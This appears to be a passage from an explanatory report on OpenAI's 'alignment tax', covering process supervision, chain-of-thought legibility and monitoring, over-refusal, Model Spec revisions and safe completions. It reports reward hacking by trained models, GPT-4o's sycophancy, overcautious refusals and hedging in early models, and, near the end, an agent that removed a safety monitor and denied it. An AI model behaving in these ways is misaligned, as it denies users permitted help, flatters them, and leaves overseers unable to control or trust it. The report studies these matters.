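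Unlike OpenAI, Uesato and colleagues measured the quality of the reasoning. They had people check solutions with a correct final answer and counted how many contained a wrong step. The rate was 12.4% for a generator trained directly on final answers and 3.8% for their best process-based method. This supports OpenAI's safety argument better than anything in OpenAI's own experiment. But the rate was also low, at 5.5%, for a generator trained against an outcome reward model, which used no human step labels and only five worked solutions, given in its prompt. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to recognise bad steps from final answers alone. Human raters often disagreed, so small differences between these figures mean little.

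### Reasoning models and final-answer rewards

As far as their developers have disclosed, the best-known reasoning models that followed did not use process supervision in the form OpenAI had proposed. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI attributed the abilities of its o1 model to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI did not say whether it rewarded individual steps. o1 solved 94.8% of MATH problems in one attempt. Ranking solutions still improved results on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school math competition, where o1 averaged 74% with one solution per problem and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000. OpenAI did not disclose how it had trained that function.

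The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open about its methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model whose reasoning training rewarded correct final answers and some formatting. The model scored 97.3% on the same 500 problems that OpenAI had held out. DeepSeek tried process reward models and dropped them. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. The model in training also learned to exploit the reward model, which then needed retraining. DeepSeek did find process reward models good at ranking finished solutions. This is consistent with what OpenAI measured, but DeepSeek's difficulties are evidence against the idea that the advantage carries over to training the generator.

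*VeriGate* (2026) describes the same trade-off: a reliable answer checker is hard to exploit but doesn't show which steps helped, while a process reward model gives more detailed feedback that may be biased. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that step labels are essential. It proves that, under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can still be large. For a 20-step solution, it would be 400 if it grew with the square of the number of steps.

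### The cost of readable reasoning

Rewarding a model only for its final answer can make its reasoning harder to follow, as OpenAI had warned. An early version of DeepSeek's model, trained this way, mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. DeepSeek added a reward for using one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

OpenAI found a similar tradeoff in its own research. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on grade-school mathematics with rewards only for correct answers. It became accurate, but people with limited time struggled to check its solutions. The researchers then rewarded solutions for being both correct and convincing to a smaller model, which they also trained to spot deliberately misleading solutions. The new solutions were easier to check but less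 accurate than those trained with final-answer rewards alone, a loss the researchers called a "legibility tax". This is a positive tax for legibility, one of the benefits OpenAI had expected from process supervision. It doesn't directly contradict the 2023 result, because the method used no step labels.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose avoiding the loss by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. People would then be checking the rewrite, which is useful for oversight only if it is faithful to the original solution.

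In 2025, OpenAI's *Chain of Thought Monitoring* advised against putting strong training pressure directly on a model's chain of thought. Rewarding correct steps in mathematics is a narrower pressure, because the reward depends on whether a calculation is valid, not on what the reasoning reveals about the model's intentions. In 2023, OpenAI had suggested extending process supervision from mathematics to "aligned" reasoning in general, which would be much harder to reconcile with the later advice.

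### Newer evidence on process rewards

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, ran the experiment that OpenAI had left out. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, rewarding either the final answer or the share of steps that matched a reference solution. Step rewards led to 63.7% accuracy and final-answer rewards to 53.8%. But on a sample of 45 questions, the reasoning was logically sound in only 22% of the step-trained model's solutions, compared with 40% for the other model. The step-trained model often rambled or contradicted itself, perhaps because it could earn rewards for correct but unnecessary steps. Giving the final answer 10% of the weight in the reward raised the share of sound solutions to 60% and lowered accuracy by less than three points. This is weak evidence because the model was so small and the questions so few, but it shows that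 a higher score can come with worse reasoning, whereas OpenAI's argument treats higher scores and better reasoning as going together.

A reward model can be better at finding faulty steps without being better at choosing correct answers. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained one model on PRM800K and another on a larger set of automatic labels. The PRM800K model was much better at finding the first wrong step, scoring 56.5 against 40.1 on ProcessBench. But when choosing the best of eight solutions, it averaged 64.9%, slightly below the other model's 65.9% and majority voting's 66.2%. This kind of test, called best-of-N, gives full credit for a correct answer with faulty steps, so a reward model can score lower because it correctly rejects such solutions. Best-of-N, the only test OpenAI used, is therefore a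 poor measure of the safety benefit.

Step labels in mathematics may no longer need much human work. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check each step of a solution and then judge whether the final answer was right, rewarding only the final judgment. Because careful checking leads to better judgments, the model also learned to find faulty steps. It scored 85.2 on ProcessBench after training on just 3,200 solutions. However, the experiment trained a checker, not a model that solves problems.

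The most successful recent use of rewards for reasoning is in proofs, which often have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade whole proofs as experts would, then used its grades to train a proof generator. At first the verifier could earn full reward by grading a flawed proof correctly but citing flaws that weren't there, so they trained another model to check its criticisms. The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and automatic labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. This supports OpenAI's view that feedback on reasoning is most valuable where answers are hard to check. It can't show whether the alignment tax is negative in such cases, because without final answers to reward, researchers can't train an outcome-supervised model for comparison.

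## Refusals and intellectual freedom in the Model Spec

Over-refusal means declining or hedging too much on a request that the developer's own policy allows. It is a kind of alignment tax because a model can know the answer to a harmless question and still be useless to the person asking. Benchmarks such as DROP and MMLU can't detect it because they contain almost nothing that a model would refuse. OpenAI reported over-refusal in its own models two years before it published a policy against it.

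### Over-caution in InstructGPT and GPT-4

Ouyang and colleagues listed excessive hedging among InstructGPT's simple mistakes. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175B model's answer began with a caveat that the result depends on the speed, the size of the pumpkin and the distance. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. The contractors may therefore have preferred hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned this preference.

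InstructGPT also made the opposite mistake. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and gave some reasons. Training the model to be bolder or more cautious would have fixed one mistake and worsened the other.

GPT-4 had a similar problem after RLHF. When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version declined to endorse smoking and suggested quitting. In the technical report, OpenAI attributed this to underspecified instructions to labellers. A ranking also records which answer a labeller preferred but not why, so a reward model can easily learn to favour refusals because they sound responsible.

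OpenAI's remedy was a second source of reward, which it called rule-based reward models. These are classifiers made by giving GPT-4 written instructions, with no extra training. Each one receives the answer to be graded, a human-written rubric and, optionally, the user's prompt. The rubric might list four classes for sorting answers: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a bad style (evasive or rambling, for example), an answer with disallowed content, or a safe answer that isn't a refusal.

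OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests for harmful content and for not refusing a separate set of prompts known to be safe. Without the safe prompts, the model could have earned full reward by refusing everything. The released GPT-4 still warned the user about smoking but also suggested places to buy cheap cigarettes, such as duty-free shops.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and followed OpenAI's policy 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. Neither figure separately measures how often the model refused requests unnecessarily.

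A later OpenAI paper did measure them. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues had a grader model estimate the probability that an answer has certain features, such as containing an apology or judging the user. They added these estimates to the ordinary reward:

$$
R = R_{RM} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i
$$

Here $R_{RM}$ is the usual reward model's score, $\phi_i$ is the probability that the answer has feature $i$, and $w_i$ is a weight fitted so that ideal answers score higher than poor ones. A model whose safety training relied on human feedback almost always avoided unsafe answers, but it avoided over-refusing on only about 85% of safe prompts. The model trained with rules scored about 97% both on avoiding unsafe answers and on avoiding over-refusals.

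Mu and colleagues also compared both models with one trained only to be helpful, and found similar scores on four general benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Unlike the InstructGPT tests, this comparison isolates the effect of safety training. It suggests that the main drawback of safety training was needless refusals, which better rewards could reduce, rather than lost ability.

### The first Model Spec

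OpenAI published the first version of the Model Spec, its document on how it intends its models to behave, in May 2024. One of its default rules was to assume good intentions. In OpenAI's example, the model should refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting, but should tell a shop owner which shoplifting methods to look out for. Anyone can claim to own a shop, so OpenAI was accepting some misuse to avoid treating honest people as suspects.

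Under the first version of the Model Spec, the model was supposed to be more timid about facts. In another example, a user says that the Earth is flat. In the approved answer, the model gives the scientific consensus but then declines to argue, because OpenAI did not want it to try to change anyone's mind.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the Model Spec pretty solid for a first attempt. One advantage of publishing it, he argued, is that outsiders can tell whether a response was intended. This is especially useful for refusals, since users can't otherwise know whether a refusal came from a policy or a training error.

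### The 2025 revision

On February 12, 2025, OpenAI released a major revision of the Model Spec that made "intellectual freedom" an explicit principle. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model isn't causing significant harm to the user or others. The model should refuse to give detailed instructions for building a bomb or violating someone's privacy, but it should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda.

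The principle appears mainly in two parts of the Spec. In "Seek the truth together", OpenAI tells the model to be objective by default, to explore any topic from any perspective, and to give critical feedback when appropriate. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the Spec's statement that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". OpenAI's position is that refusal also steers the user, though a cautious developer might think of it as the neutral choice.

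"Stay in bounds" sets out when the model should refuse. OpenAI intended this version of the Spec to cover every reason for refusing a user or developer, so over-refusal has a fairly exact meaning. A model makes this mistake when it refuses for a reason that isn't in the Spec and no developer has told it to refuse.

In one of the Spec's examples, reprinted in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer notes that the industry is heavily regulated and competitive, then gives the plan. The answer marked as a violation starts with ethical questions for the user to consider. By this standard, the early GPT-4's reply about cigarettes was clearly wrong, and even the released model's warning about smoking looks doubtful.

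Alongside user freedom, the February 2025 Model Spec lists the aims of preventing serious harm and protecting OpenAI's "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage (OpenAI, 2025). Protecting the company's reputation could justify refusing a request that is merely embarrassing to it, so the commitment to intellectual freedom depends on how narrowly OpenAI defines the exceptions.

### The chain of command

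The Spec resolves conflicts between instructions through a chain of command, which gives every instruction a level of authority. In February 2025 OpenAI's own rules came first, followed by developers' and users' instructions. In September OpenAI split the top level into "root" and "system". The table shows who can change a Spec rule at each level, according to the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025).

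| Level of the rule | Who can change it in a conversation |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, through a system message |
| Developer | Developers as well as OpenAI |
| User | Users as well, if they ask explicitly |
| Guideline | Users as well, even if they only imply it |

A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Objectivity is a user-level default, so a user can ask for a one-sided essay, but the model shouldn't write one just because it guesses the user would like it. OpenAI says it prefers to put as many rules as possible at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic.

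Two features of this design leave room for over-refusal. First, the model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict, so OpenAI does treat doing nothing as the safe choice at the highest level. Second, developers may impose stricter rules on their users. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it expects overly restrictive products to lose customers, but that market pressure does little for users whose employer or school chose the product.

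### Measuring adherence to the Spec

The Spec describes intended behaviour and contains no measurements of lost capability. Neither OpenAI's February 2025 announcement nor its 2026 article on the Spec uses the term "alignment tax". OpenAI has instead measured how often its models follow the Spec.

For the first such test, in February 2025, OpenAI collected difficult prompts for each principle, using both model-written prompts and expert review. Its preliminary results showed significant improvement over its best system from May 2024. OpenAI believed that better alignment explained most of the improvement, but acknowledged that policy changes might explain some of it.

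The reservation is especially important for refusals, because a model from May 2024 might avoid a controversial topic exactly as OpenAI then wanted and still fail a test based on the 2025 rules. Grading both models against both versions of the Spec would separate changes in the models from changes in the rules. In March 2026, OpenAI released a broader set of tests, Model Spec Evals, and again reported improvement over time, with a small effect from judging older models by newer policies.

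Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only part of the alignment tax. Overall adherence could rise because the model refuses fewer requests needlessly, which lets users do more, or because it refuses more harmful requests, which lets them do less.

### Political pressure or long-held policy

OpenAI published the 2025 revision about three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Trump's allies had accused AI companies of censoring conservative views, and in TechCrunch's *OpenAI tries to 'uncensor' ChatGPT* (2025), Maxwell Zeff suggested that OpenAI might be trying to win favour with the new administration. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this to TechCrunch and said the change reflected a "long-held belief in giving users more control".

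The history of refusals at least partly supports OpenAI's denial. OpenAI was already rewarding GPT-4 for answering safe requests in 2023, and it published the first Model Spec, with its rule about good intentions, six months before the election. But this history doesn't explain why OpenAI made intellectual freedom a prominent theme when it did. Politics may well have influenced how OpenAI presented a policy it already had.

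### From refusals to safe completions

In August 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI changed how its models handle risky requests. Earlier safety training had taught models to comply or refuse mainly by judging the user's intent. This works badly when the answer has both innocent and dangerous uses. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework mixture may be planning a display or a bomb, and the wording may not reveal which.

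*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement, which judges the answer instead of the user. One score measures how safe the answer is and another how helpful it is, and the reward is their product. An answer can earn helpfulness points by doing what the user asked or by explaining what the model can't provide and offering a safe alternative. Invented scores for the firework question show the effect:

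| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures and a wiring plan | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General principles and advice on licensed equipment | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Under this reward, a bare refusal scores barely higher than a dangerous answer, while a safe and partly useful answer scores far higher than both.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, which had the older refusal training. Because the two models differ in many other ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which only the safety training changed. In both comparisons, the new method made models more helpful and safer, especially on requests with both innocent and harmful uses. The remaining unsafe answers were also less severe.

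That would be a negative alignment tax in the same sense as OpenAI's claim about process supervision, but it does not show that the new method has no alignment tax compared with no safety training. The partial answer still leaves a legitimate fireworks technician without the exact figures they need.

OpenAI added the change to the Spec in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe safe completion as a new "refusal style" that should make answers near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent.

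### Political bias and flattery

In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of one part of "Seek the truth together", in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions and with different amounts of emotion. A model grades each answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias. OpenAI counted refusing to engage with a political question for no good reason as one of these, in line with the Spec's wording about agendas.

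OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than earlier models, of which o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107 on the worst cases. The models rarely refused political questions needlessly. They more often showed bias by stating opinions as their own, covering one side more fully or echoing the user's emotional language. Strongly worded liberal questions had a larger effect on bias than strongly worded conservative ones.

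OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT aren't about politics, so the share of biased answers among political conversations would be more informative. OpenAI graded the answers with one of its own models, using its own definition of bias.

The most serious failure to follow the Spec in this period was sycophancy, not excessive refusal. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model praise poor ideas and endorse users' doubts and angry impulses, although the February Spec had told models not to be sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

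OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a trial with a small group of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

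Sycophancy complicates any attempt to measure the alignment tax by user approval. The flattering model scored better on OpenAI's ratings at the time, so removing the flattery would have counted as a loss. When it launched GPT-5, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. This change helps users who want accurate advice, but OpenAI conceded at the launch that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction.

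### Later revisions

OpenAI made the Model Spec more cautious in several revisions after February 2025. The October 27, 2025 version extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, where the model should acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. It also added a root-level rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model. In December, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse some kinds of role-play and requests for help with dangerous activities. These rules give the model more reasons to refuse, but OpenAI intends those refusals, so they don't count as over-refusal. Critics can still think the policy itself is too strict.

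The August 18, 2026 version clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". These changes address faults OpenAI had seen in InstructGPT, which accepted a false premise when it explained why people should eat socks after meditating. Correcting a false premise can still help the user, while accepting it misleads them and refusing the question teaches them nothing.

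### The October 2026 rewrite

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. "Stay in bounds" and "Seek the truth together" are no longer main headings. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that this was the eighth version and that the chain of command is now part of the section on human intent.

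OpenAI kept most of its rules on refusal when it updated the Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy fundamentally the same and the "red lines", such as never helping to build weapons of mass destruction, unchanged. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also kept its preference for rules that users can override. Objectivity is still the default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

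The argument for user freedom now rests more on people's right to make their own decisions. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as the decision itself. OpenAI also warns against answering a request for help with an unwanted lecture, the same fault as in the tobacco example.

In a new example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants to order a lava cake. Placing the order without comment and flatly refusing are both violations. In the approved response, the model asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the rewrite is that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The lava cake example does involve a real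 conflict between two of the user's requests, but the stakes are low.

When a model acts on a user's behalf, caution can also mean interrupting the work. The new Spec requires the model to get explicit permission before causing side effects that would burden the user far more than the request implies, or harm other people beyond what social norms allow. OpenAI moved the general rule on side effects from root to user level, which gives users more power to relax it. A new root-level rule requires the model to cooperate when authorised people want to monitor, correct or stop it, even when it is confident that they are wrong. Stopping may leave a task unfinished, which OpenAI accepts for the sake of oversight.

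Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. In its March 2026 article, OpenAI said such gaps can arise when training lags behind the text, accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour, misses unusual cases, or produces good answers for reasons that don't carry over to new situations. A needless refusal today may therefore come from a training failure, even though OpenAI's written policy already forbids it.
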